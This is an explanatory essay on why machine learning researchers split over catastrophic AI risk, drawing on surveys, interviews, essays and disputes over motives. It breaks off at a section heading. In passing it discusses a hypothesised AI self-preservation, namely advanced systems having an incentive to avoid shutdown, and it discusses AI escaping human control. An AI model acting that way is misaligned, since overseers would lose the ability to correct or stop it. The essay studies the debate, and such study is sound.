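# Competing explanations for the split among machine learning researchers over catastrophic risk from AI

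## What the split is and how it has been measured

In machine learning, programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Nearly all of today's AI is built this way. Machine learning researchers disagree about catastrophic risk, the chance that advanced AI will cause human extinction, a permanent loss of human control, or death on a mass scale. Concerned researchers think this risk is large enough to deserve priority now, while sceptical researchers think it is negligible, too speculative to act on, or overstated.

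People also disagree about why researchers who read the same papers reach such different conclusions. One explanation is that the alarm and moral pressure in the warnings put researchers off. Other proposed explanations are money and careers, attachment to open-source software, scientific training, expectations about how soon powerful AI will arrive, and honest disagreement over the arguments. Choosing between them requires an accurate picture of the split, and the surveys give very different ones.

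### Concerned and sceptical researchers

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could wipe out humanity, while LeCun thinks this fear is misplaced.

Some researchers who worry about catastrophic risk describe it in very strong terms. Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal who runs a nonprofit devoted to the risks of AI, states his position in his title, *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026). Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback, said in September 2026 that he saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). According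 to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he expects that if companies build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, without better ways of making its aims match ours, people will lose control of it for good, and most of them could then die. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and calls that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

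Sceptical researchers object for different reasons. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, filled in a questionnaire about the future of AI in 2023 and later regretted it. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that the questionnaire dwelt on "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying a mechanism, and that such talk obscured duller and more urgent problems. A researcher could share his complaint about missing evidence without sharing the one about misplaced attention, or the reverse. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), is harder to classify. He objects to asking "how much should we worry?" and wants research that works through each risk carefully, which some concerned researchers would also support.

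### Asking for a probability

The questionnaire that van Erven regretted came from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, and is the source of most of the percentages cited in this debate. The group asked researchers almost the same questions in 2016, 2022 and October 2023, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). For the 2023 wave, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues approached about 20,000 people who had recently published in the journal JMLR or at one of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI). Of these, 2,778 answered, about one in seven. The results appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* only in October 2025, but they record what researchers thought in the autumn of 2023.

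Every respondent got a question about the long-run effect of "high-level machine intelligence", defined as unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume such machines would one day exist and divide 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also got one of three questions that mentioned extinction directly.

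| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 38% |
| AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing extinction or such disempowerment | 661 | 51% |
| AI advances causing extinction or such disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 41% |

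On the question that everyone answered, the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. The mean was higher because a minority gave high estimates. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were likelier than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

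In 2023, about 70% of those asked wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks. But 55% of another subset thought that people's concerns about future AI risks stem "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" from misunderstandings of AI research. A researcher can easily believe both, so who counts as concerned and who counts as sceptical depends on which of the two answers is used to sort them.

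### Asking for a worry

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that a team at University College London (UCL) ran in the summer of 2024. The team thought that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as oracles and hides how varied and unsure their views are. They invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers, picked at random from an online repository, and got 4,260 usable responses, 77% of them from people in universities or research organisations. One question was open-ended: "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

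The survey team coded the 3,718 answers by hand, with up to three codes for each. The most common concern was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%). Existential risk, the team's label for fears that advanced AI could do catastrophic or irreversible harm, came up less often (3.4%) than hype (5.1%). One respondent wrote, "Nothing, it's just a software." On a separate question, 87% said that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% said that the risks are greater.

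O'Donovan and colleagues concluded that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology whose dangers lie in how people use it. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who did most of the coding, read the result as a corrective to media hype but added that a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI or aligning it, which means matching its aims to human ones. The team coded those answers separately, as "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). Added to the 3.4%, these come to 12%, or less if some answers carried two of the codes. A combined 12% would be more than any single category on the list, but merging categories would also raise the totals for rival worries, since nearly a quarter of all answers mentioned some form of misuse or careless use. The ranking therefore depends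 a good deal on how finely the answers are divided, but under any grouping the people who name something like loss of control are a small minority.

### Why the two pictures differ

A researcher can be sure that AI will flood the world with false information and also think there is a one-in-twenty chance that it ends in extinction. She would answer 5% if asked for the probability of extinction, but may well answer "misinformation" if asked for her greatest worry. These answers are consistent, and a field made up entirely of people like her would produce both the headline that researchers see a 5% chance of extinction and the headline that they worry most about misinformation.

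There is some evidence that the real field is a bit like this. Grace and colleagues also gave some respondents a list of eleven scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion at 79%. Dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, drew 73%. So when given a list, the AI Impacts respondents were most concerned about much the same things as the UCL respondents. Nobody seems to have asked the same people both the probability question and the open question, which would settle how much of the gap is due to wording.

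An open question that allows only one answer counts only the researchers who think of extinction unprompted and rank it as their top worry, so 3.4% is a poor estimate of how many take the risk seriously. A probability question has the opposite fault, because it raises extinction with people who may never have considered it and then requires a number. The meaning of that number is also unclear. Axios noted that inside an AI company a 10% estimate can mean enormous uncertainty about something without precedent, while most people would take a 10% chance of a crash as a reason not to board an aircraft.

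Dietterich read the AI Impacts survey's questions and declined to take part because of how they were framed. He told Scientific American that many came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything, which not every researcher accepts. He argued that almost any result from such questions could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risks carefully, and the survey did not ask them to justify their answers.

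The results allow a partial check on the point about assumptions. Only the question about overall impact had the assumption built in, and it produced the lowest share of high estimates, 38%, compared with 41% to 51% for the other three. If the assumption had inflated the answers, one would expect its share to be higher. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the overall question also asked people to divide 100% among five outcomes. Dietterich's broader complaint still stands, because all four questions named extinction and so can't show what researchers would have said if nobody had raised it.

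Wording affected other answers in the survey more than it affected the answers in the table. When Grace and colleagues fixed the probabilities and asked for years, the combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance within 17 years. When they fixed the years and asked for probabilities, it took 34. The forecast also gave machines an even chance of outdoing people at all *tasks* by 2047, but at all *occupations* only by 2116, although the two seem to describe nearly the same event. In the table, more people gave at least a 10% chance to extinction through loss of control than to AI causing extinction at all, even though the first is one form of the second. Different people answered each version, and the four-point gap could be chance. But because estimates in the survey can depend so much on wording, they are better evidence that many researchers refuse to rule out catastrophe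 than that its probability is 5% rather than 2% or 15%.

The results also depend on who answers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that three-quarters of a group of forecasters, whom it describes as roughly "junior AI professionals", gave more than a 10% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. That is about twice the share among the AI Impacts respondents. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the AI Impacts survey. She suspected that it drew junior people with fewer emails to answer, and noted that its six venues leave out the main conferences on AI ethics. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to estimates of extremely bad outcomes, and that most groups replied at similar rates. But these checks cover traits like career stage, and can't show whether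 people who find the whole subject silly ignored the survey.

### Faster or slower

Researchers' policy preferences are distinct from their estimates of risk. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future. Five percent chose "much slower", 30% "somewhat slower", 27% the current speed, 23% "somewhat faster" and 16% "much faster". Respondents were split almost evenly between slowing down (35%) and speeding up (39%), but four in five chose one of the three moderate answers.

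The UCL team asked instead whether AI should be developed "as quickly as possible". About four in ten disagreed and 29% agreed, in figures reported by Tech Brew (2025). These answers lean towards caution, though the statement is also more extreme than "somewhat faster". In the same survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, is inevitable. These researchers were more likely than the disbelievers to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%), but also more likely to want AI developed as fast as possible. A researcher's views on pace are therefore not a reliable guide to their estimate of the danger, or the reverse.

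Both surveys predate reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and nearly all of the recent progress in automating AI research. The later evidence is harder to interpret. In a smaller poll of 475 AAAI members, summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues, 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing general intelligence directly. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies, the firms that train the most capable models, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, and John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines. The signatories warned that automated AI research could carry capabilities beyond human understanding or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing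 it, but did not ask for a slowdown itself. Unlike a survey, a petition records only the people who agree with it, so this one doesn't show how many employees held other views.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development. This figure is not directly comparable with the 35% from 2023. The 2023 question was about the speed of AI progress in general and offered no option to stop, while the new figure concerns frontier development and combines those who would slow it with those who would stop it. Without confirmation of the sample and the exact wording, it is unclear whether the higher figure reflects changed minds, a different group of researchers or a different question.

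### Four things that people call the split

The best documented form of the split is a wide spread of estimates. Researchers' answers in 2023 ranged from extreme optimism to extreme pessimism and covered everything in between. This spread can be explained without appealing to motives or group loyalties, because people guessing at an unprecedented event with little data will disagree, and vague questions will make them disagree more.

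Averages can't show whether researchers fall into two distinct clusters. If ten researchers put the risk at 1%, 3%, 5% and so on up to 19%, their mean and median are both 10%. If five say 1% and five say 19%, the mean and median are the same, but there are two camps with nobody in the middle. Only the second pattern calls for a cause that drives views apart or keeps them apart. The evidence for two camps is mixed. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports two clusters of belief, but the sample was small and the response rate was about 10%. According to a summary by O'Donovan and colleagues, Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard found several groups among 2,352 AI scientists, the largest of which (40.9%) saw both high risks and high benefits. This counts against the idea that the field consists of enthusiasts and alarmists. But they asked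 about AI's effects on society in general, so there could still be two camps on extinction.

A third possibility is that the split is between institutions, such as companies and universities, or safety organisations and ethics conferences. Such a split can arise through hiring alone, without any individual changing their mind. Karanam reports that the share naming existential risk was about the same in industry and academia, which counts against the simplest version of this division. The differences may lie between particular employers or research communities, which a survey that sorts people only by sector would miss.

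The split also involves personal hostility. Field describes an online debate that has begun to turn "tribal", with "doomer" and "accelerationist" used as terms of abuse. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies efforts to raise awareness of AI risk, told Scientific American that "backlash is coming" against effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has come to treat AI as a leading threat to humanity. Hostility can rise without any change in researchers' risk estimates, and two people whose estimates differ by a factor of ten may get on well. The manner of the warnings could plausibly explain the hostility. It is a much less obvious explanation for the spread of estimates, and evidence that it caused the hostility does not show that it caused the spread.

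### Explaining a belief and refuting it

Every explanation of the split describes why some people believe what they do, and it is easy to mistake that for evidence that they are wrong. The dispute over the AI Impacts survey is an example. Critics pointed out that the group had taken money from organisations tied to effective altruism, and suggested that this shaped the questions. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to the idea that AI will drive humanity extinct, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think.

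If the critics are right about the influence of the money, that is a good reason to read the questions with suspicion, but it can't show that the questions are bad, let alone that the risk is small. Dietterich's objection to the built-in assumption is stronger because it concerns the questionnaire itself, and it would hold even if a sceptical foundation had paid for the work. Likewise, even if a researcher at a frontier company dismisses the risk because their salary depends on doing so, the risk may still be negligible.

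Explaining why someone holds an opinion can lower the opinion's value as evidence. An expert's belief is evidence about the risk only if the expert would have been less likely to hold it had the facts been different. If a researcher would be sceptical whether or not the danger were real, because of pay, loyalty or irritation with the people giving the warnings, an outsider can learn nothing about the danger from that scepticism. The right response is to disregard it, not to count it as evidence for the other side. The same applies to a researcher who is alarmed only because all their friends are. In both cases, the explanation doesn't refute the researcher's arguments, and someone still has to examine them.

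## The view that alarm and moral pressure turned researchers away

On this view, many researchers are sceptical because of the way other people warned them. The warnings used frightening language, asked for drastic measures, and carried an accusation, since anyone who thinks advanced AI could kill everybody must think the people building it are putting everybody in danger. Researchers who might have listened to a calmer case disliked this one and became more sceptical. This is called reactive polarization, in which opinion moves away from a message because of its manner or its messenger.

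### Amodei's account of the backlash

Dario Amodei, who runs the frontier AI company Anthropic, gives a prominent statement of this view in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, most of which is itself a warning about AI. He asks people to avoid "doomerism", by which he means both the belief that doom is inevitable and any "quasi-religious" way of thinking about AI risk. His impression is that when worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top", often through sensational social media accounts. In his view, they put people off by sounding like religion or science fiction, and they demanded drastic measures that the evidence could not support. He thinks it was clear even then that a backlash would follow and that the issue would become "culturally polarized and therefore gridlocked".

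Amodei complains here about language and about demands that went further than the evidence. Only the complaint about language is clearly about outreach, the deliberate attempts to persuade people of the risk. A researcher who thinks the evidence for catastrophe is thin disagrees with the argument itself, and will find a call to halt AI extreme however politely someone puts it.

Amodei is also writing about politics and culture, and he does not say that machine learning researchers turned away. He observes in a footnote that the public, unlike policymakers, seems very concerned about AI's risks. The public presumably saw the same sensational accounts, so if these put people off, they affected some groups and not others.

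Others have applied the idea to people who work on AI. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, warn that tying AI safety to human extinction may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, and may create resistance to safety measures among those who don't expect extinction. They describe "a divisive and sometimes unhealthy atmosphere". Their review of 383 papers shows how much safety research deals with practical problems such as noisy data and attacks on models, but they did not measure the resistance.

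Some concerned researchers blame their own side too. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI safety experts about the state of their field. The mistakes they named included putting people off with weird or extreme views, staying insular, arguing too theoretically and advocating a pause in AI development.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who predicted a backlash against effective altruism, puts more weight on who is speaking. She told Scientific American that the movement's reputation was deteriorating and that "more and more people" were reconsidering whether it should set the agenda for the AI industry. If she is right, a mild statement from a distrusted organisation may be no more persuasive than an alarming one. Katja Grace seemed to accept this when she said that criticism of her survey group for being effective altruists was "probably hard to head off".

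*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes something similar between two groups that both worry about AI. One is most concerned about harms that AI already does, such as discrimination, and the other about future systems that nobody can control. The paper treats the angry response to a March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models as a sign of "a nascent, identity-based conflict". It also repeats an anecdote in which people from the second group went to AI ethics conferences and asked attendees, very directly, why they dismissed the risk of rogue AI. The questioners may have thought this normal, but the attendees felt interrogated and came away uncomfortable and distrustful. The story is second-hand and most of the people in it are not sceptical machine learning researchers, but it shows how manner alone could damage trust.

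### Mowshowitz's reply

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and is more worried than Amodei, calls Amodei's account a "false narrative" in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He considers "doomerism" a slur, or at least an attack on the person, and says "quasi-religious" lowers the status of anyone more worried than Amodei without answering their arguments. He adds that any plain description of very powerful AI will sound like science fiction, and that Amodei opened his own essay with a scene from the film *Contact*.

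Mowshowitz mainly blames the backlash on "a coordinated effort by power and economic interests". He also blames the passage of time, because people acted as if still being alive meant the warnings were overblown. He does think that the pause letter was a mistake and that several proposed laws set their computing-power thresholds too low. But he finds most of the people involved "extraordinarily restrained", and argues that with too much restraint, nobody hears the warning.

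Neither man offers data. Mowshowitz's objection to the label is reasonable, but it doesn't show what caused the backlash, because an unfair comparison with religion can still put people off. He says those who make the comparison are "engaging in low-level pattern matching". If many researchers do that, the warnings did alienate them, and the two men disagree only about who is to blame.

The disagreement about causes is easier to test. If alarming language caused the scepticism, it should have grown most among people who heard the most strident warnings. If economic interests caused it, it should have grown most among people with the most to lose financially. If the passage of time caused it, it should have grown even among people who had barely heard the warnings. Harlan Stewart, whom Mowshowitz quotes, complains that Amodei never specifies which critics he means. This makes Amodei's claim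 hard to check, because it is unclear which messages to look for.

### From an off-putting message to a lower estimate

Outreach could have made researchers more sceptical in the way this view proposes only if four things happened in order, and each needs its own evidence.

| Step | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|
| A researcher meets a warning and finds it off-putting | Researchers' ratings of real warnings, next to their ratings of the same content in a calmer form |
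| The researcher trusts the people behind it less | A measure of trust before and after, or reactions to one text under different authors' names |
| The researcher refuses to read further | A record of what researchers read or declined afterwards, next to the same record for researchers who never met the warning |
| The researcher's position hardens | The same person's risk estimate before, just after and months later, next to the estimates of a group that never met the warning |

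An alarming warning can put off many researchers but make only a few of them more sceptical, because some drop out at each step between the two reactions. Suppose half of the people who reach each step go on to the next. Of 100 researchers who encounter the warning, 50 find it off-putting, 25 lose trust, about 12 stop reading and about 6 end up more sceptical.

Refusing to read about the risk also doesn't by itself lower a researcher's estimate of it. Someone who put the risk at 2% in 2022 and then ignored the subject may still put it at 2%. If colleagues kept reading and raised their estimates, the gap would grow even though nobody had lowered theirs. Outreach would then have contributed to the split, but a study that looked only for falling estimates would miss it.

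### Which readings researchers preferred

The most direct evidence on what researchers find off-putting comes from a small pilot study, *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022). Vael Gates, who had interviewed nearly a hundred AI researchers earlier that year, and Collin Burns gave introductory essays and talks about AI safety to 28 randomly selected authors from three major machine learning conferences. Participants rated each piece from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was.

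A series of blog posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt scored highest on the three ratings combined. A talk by Gates and an essay by Sam Bowman addressed to researchers who work on language came next, followed by pieces by John Schulman and Stuart Russell. Pieces by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith came last, although Gates and Burns thought they were great and knew they were popular among effective altruists. In their comments, respondents objected to philosophical approaches, an emphasis on fears and a focus on existential risk. They wanted to see empirical evidence and hear from AI researchers.

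This supports the first step, because some researchers clearly find some warnings off-putting. It fits Amodei's version less well, because the pieces were introductory essays and talks, not the sensational social media posts he has in mind. Carlsmith's, the least popular, is a careful philosophical argument. Philosophy, which can be sober, was at least part of what put these researchers off. Moral pressure does not appear among the recurring criticisms, though the choice of readings may explain that.

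The ratings do not measure changed beliefs. Gates and Burns asked respondents about their agreement with a piece, but not how much it had changed their minds. One commenter on the study wanted the second question instead of the first. Steinhardt's series is mainly about how AI systems behave differently as they get bigger, and it discusses AI risk only in part of the last of its four posts. A reader could agree with nearly all of it without changing their view of catastrophe. Another commenter pointed out that an article with nothing about AI risk might have won.

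A less popular piece might persuade more people. One commenter guessed that a typical researcher would read Steinhardt's posts and carry on as before, whereas someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that alignment is a real field of research and hear the basic arguments for catastrophic risk. Gates replied that they had no data on this and could think of other possibilities.

The pieces also differed in content, author and format. Researchers may have disliked the ones that argue for catastrophic risk because they disagreed with the conclusion, or because they didn't recognise the author. Gates thought the author's standing mattered, but the study could not isolate its effect. A proper test would keep the content fixed and change only the tone or the author's name.

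### Distrust without disbelief

There is better testimony that researchers distrusted the people warning them. Krueger told Transformer, for *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, that until quite recently most academics wrote off people focused on existential risk as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared the suspicion to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Her comparison is very close to Amodei's language, and it comes from inside the research community.

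Some of this distrust is a reaction to the claims themselves rather than to how they are presented. Krueger has also written that some established researchers think very little of LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers publish, because its users have endorsed claims without good support, such as that AIs will be "rational agents". These researchers would probably reject the same claims if they were put more politely.

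Researchers' distrust of people who warn about catastrophe can also result from their doubts about the risk, which is the reverse of what the outreach explanation says. The revised version of *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) suggests that one root of the conflict is disagreement over how likely out-of-control AI is. It lists several disputes that follow from this, including how far people who voice the concern can be assumed to be acting in good faith. If a researcher thinks a danger is close to impossible, people who keep talking about it and raise money to prevent it look either foolish or insincere.

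People can also dislike the campaigners and still think they are right about the danger. Mowshowitz thinks the pause letter was a mistake, but he also thinks AI could kill everyone. Amodei considers some of the loudest voices unreasonable, but he writes that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026" than in 2023. The experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* who complained about extreme views work professionally on AI safety. These objections did not lead any of them to lower their estimate of the risk.

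Many researchers also doubt the danger but evidently don't object to people working on it. In Field's survey of 111 experts, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, but only 17% agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. Asking researchers only whether they are tired of "doomers" would therefore be a poor way to learn what they think of the risk.

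### What Gates heard from 97 researchers

Gates's interviews give some idea of how researchers respond when someone puts the arguments to them directly. Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, spoke to 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. Gates found 92 of them through submissions to two large conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and the other five through acquaintances' recommendations. Gates asked what they made of the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates also asked about the argument that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off.

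Fifty-five researchers called the first argument valid at some point in the conversation, and 40 responded without ever doing so. For the argument about being shut off, the figures were 55 and 36. The count leaned toward acceptance, because it included anyone who called an argument valid even once, whatever else they said.

About three-quarters of the researchers had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Those who knew of alignment were slightly more likely to accept the argument about it. If contact with these ideas had mostly put researchers off, one would expect the opposite. The pattern doesn't rule out a backlash, since people who find an idea plausible are more likely to read about it. But roughly 25 researchers who had never heard of alignment did not accept the argument when Gates explained it, and irritation with the alignment community is unlikely to explain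 their doubts. Another 30 who had never heard of it did accept the argument.

Researchers gave mostly technical reasons for rejecting the arguments. They said nobody would design a system's objective that way, testing would catch the problem, or people or other AI systems would monitor it. This counts somewhat against the view that alarm and moral pressure turned them away, though people don't always know why they reject an idea, and few would tell a friendly interviewer that they find people like the interviewer annoying.

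In July 2022 Gates emailed 86 of the researchers again, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said that it had led them to do something new in their work. The high reply rate suggests that the conversations hadn't made people unwilling to engage. The 51% is harder to interpret, because Gates did not ask which way their beliefs had moved, and a researcher who had become more sceptical could also have answered yes. Of those who had accepted the alignment argument, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the rest. Those who had doubted the argument may have become slightly more persuaded by it or surer of their doubts.

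The interview sample favours outreach. Gates later said that the invitation did not mention AI safety and that very few people responded, which biased the sample towards "friendly" people. During the interviews, 24 of 58 researchers said they had changed their minds about something, but Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have done so. A private conversation with a polite academic is also very different from the kind of message that Amodei blames. The interviews are decent evidence that calm outreach doesn't alienate willing listeners, but weak evidence about the effects of alarm or moral pressure.

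### Gains as well as losses

Outreach that alienated some researchers may still have succeeded overall. Suppose a campaign persuades twenty researchers and alienates ten. The ten complain publicly about alarmism. The twenty take up safety research, and within a few years nobody asks how they became concerned. Someone who counted only the complaints would conclude that the campaign had backfired, although it persuaded twice as many researchers as it alienated. The campaign would also have widened the split by adding people to both ends, so outreach can drive researchers apart without backfiring.

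There are signs that interest in AI safety has grown among researchers. Saphra told Transformer that safety had become a "super, super hot topic" in academic computer science. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs people early in their research careers with mentors in AI safety, rose roughly twentyfold in three years. Outreach can't explain all of this growth, because AI also became far more capable over the same period, and money and jobs in safety grew. The loss of goodwill that some people blame on outreach could likewise have had other causes.

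The closest thing to before-and-after figures on a blunt message is a survey from March 2026. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, after which the audience asked questions. Both before and after the event, 89 people chose a range for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded.

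Afterwards, 29 people gave a higher range, 6 gave a lower one and 54 gave the same one. The average estimate rose from about 51% to 57%. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments before, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. But of the 10 who described their knowledge of the arguments as "expert level", none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

Those two could reflect a backlash among the well informed, or they could be chance. Kestin and Soares offer another explanation, that experts were better able to appreciate the counterarguments. One counterargument was that language models may be better at interpreting human goals because they learn from human writing. The data provide no way to tell a reaction against Soares from agreement with a point Kestin raised.

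Before the talk, people who knew the arguments well gave about the same estimates as people who did not. Afterward, the better informed tended to give lower estimates than the others, mostly because the hour-long talk had persuaded newcomers. If something similar happened among machine learning researchers, outreach could have helped to produce the split with very little reactive polarization.

The Harvard figures can't show that it did. Only 8 of the 89 respondents were faculty or academic researchers. There was no comparison group, and people answered straight after the talk, when they may have felt some pressure to agree. The audience had also chosen to attend and was unusually worried to begin with. Anyone put off by the book's title had presumably stayed away, so the survey would have missed the people who matter most to the outreach explanation. Field's reading experiment, which did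 use researchers, found only small and inconclusive shifts towards concern.

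## The view that money and career interests shape beliefs

Each side accuses the other of motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to reach the conclusion one wants to be true. One accusation is that people who build AI for a living find its dangers hard to admit, and Mowshowitz blamed the backlash against warnings on economic interests. Sceptical researchers say that people who warn of the dangers gain donations, attention and convenient laws by doing so.

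### Bengio's account of himself

The best-known testimony for the first version is Yoshua Bengio's account of his own thinking. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, published in August 2023, he explained how he had changed his mind that year. He had earlier read a draft of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's 2019 book about losing control of superhuman AI, and had understood the argument but did not let it affect his work. Human-level AI seemed to him decades or centuries away. He was glad that some people studied safety, and he kept trying to make neural networks reason.

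When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, Yoshua Bengio first looked for its failures. Within a month or two, he was more impressed by it than reassured by the failures he had found. He came to expect human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence, and signed the open letter calling for a pause. He found the change painful because it meant questioning the value of his own work. He wrote that people want to believe they are doing good, and that human nature leads them to brush such thoughts aside or take comfort in "reassuring arguments".

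Three years later, Bengio (2026) was harder on himself. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, he told researchers at those companies that he had fallen into "the trap of motivated reasoning", believing what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved.

Money plays almost no part in Bengio's story. He was a professor, and he stood to lose the belief that his life's work was good for the world. If this kind of pride matters, it should be strongest in people who have worked in the field for decades, whoever employs them, and a survey of pay alone would not measure it.

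His account can also be read more simply. Russell's arguments did not persuade him while he thought the danger was remote, and he changed his mind when a new system made him revise his view of the timing. Someone with no pride at stake might have done the same. He discusses that evidence at length in the 2023 account, but puts the motive first in the 2026 one, which he wrote to persuade people to leave their jobs. The earlier account is probably the better record, since he wrote it within months of the events. In it he also said that biases were probably still affecting his thinking, and he asked people on both sides to examine the emotions behind their certainty.

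### Alarm as a source of income

Andrew Ng, a prominent sceptic and co-founder of the research team Google Brain, argued that people who warn of AI catastrophe can also benefit from their position. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, published in the Halloween issue of the newsletter The Batch, he wrote that large companies can use fear to place regulatory burdens on competitors, including those that release open weights. In his view, entrepreneurs can use it to interest investors, because a technology powerful enough to destroy the world must be worth a lot. He added that fear attracts attention, lets people present themselves as saviours, and creates business for firms that help others comply with new rules.

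Ng also described how alarm might grow in one person. A researcher gets praise for a mild statement about the dangers of AI and so makes a stronger one. After a few such steps, the researcher keeps going to stay consistent with earlier statements. This is a reasonable account of how anyone becomes attached to a public position, but it applies just as well to a sceptic who has mocked the fear in front of a large audience. Ng warned that the motives behind a particular person's actions are "hard to guess" and said he prefers to argue about policies on their merits.

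In May 2023 Thomas Dietterich told VentureBeat that organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for AI Safety get their money by convincing donors that AI threatens human existence. He did not question their sincerity, and he said that researchers like him likewise get grants by convincing government agencies and companies that better AI will bring benefits.

Expressing alarm about AI can also hurt a researcher's career. Sara Hooker, who then ran the non-profit research lab Cohere for AI, told VentureBeat that existential risk had been a "fringe topic" at a major machine learning conference that month, and that the few people who raised it felt marginalised. Expressing alarm might therefore help a researcher win a grant from a worried donor but damage their standing among colleagues.

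By 2026 the sums were much larger, and critics had begun to treat the companies' warnings as advertising. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* points out that Anthropic raised $30 billion seventeen days after Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, and calls the essay "a pitch deck too". The article also argues that Amodei's proposals, such as transparency laws and progressive taxation, are too modest for someone who really thinks AI could soon destabilise civilisation. It notes that more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees had sold $6.6 billion of shares, an average of about $11 million each.

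The seventeen days prove little, since investors had many other reasons to buy into Anthropic and had presumably been discussing the deal before the essay came out. The point about modest proposals is stronger, because it concerns what a sincere person would do. Amodei has since gone further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which acknowledges that people accuse his company of hype and of seeking favourable regulation, and calls for slowing the rate at which AI models improve. A critic can reply that a slowdown imposed on everyone would protect the companies already in front. But if critics treat modest proposals as evidence that Amodei is insincere and drastic ones as evidence that he is protecting his lead, no proposal could count in his favour.

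### An explanation that fits everything

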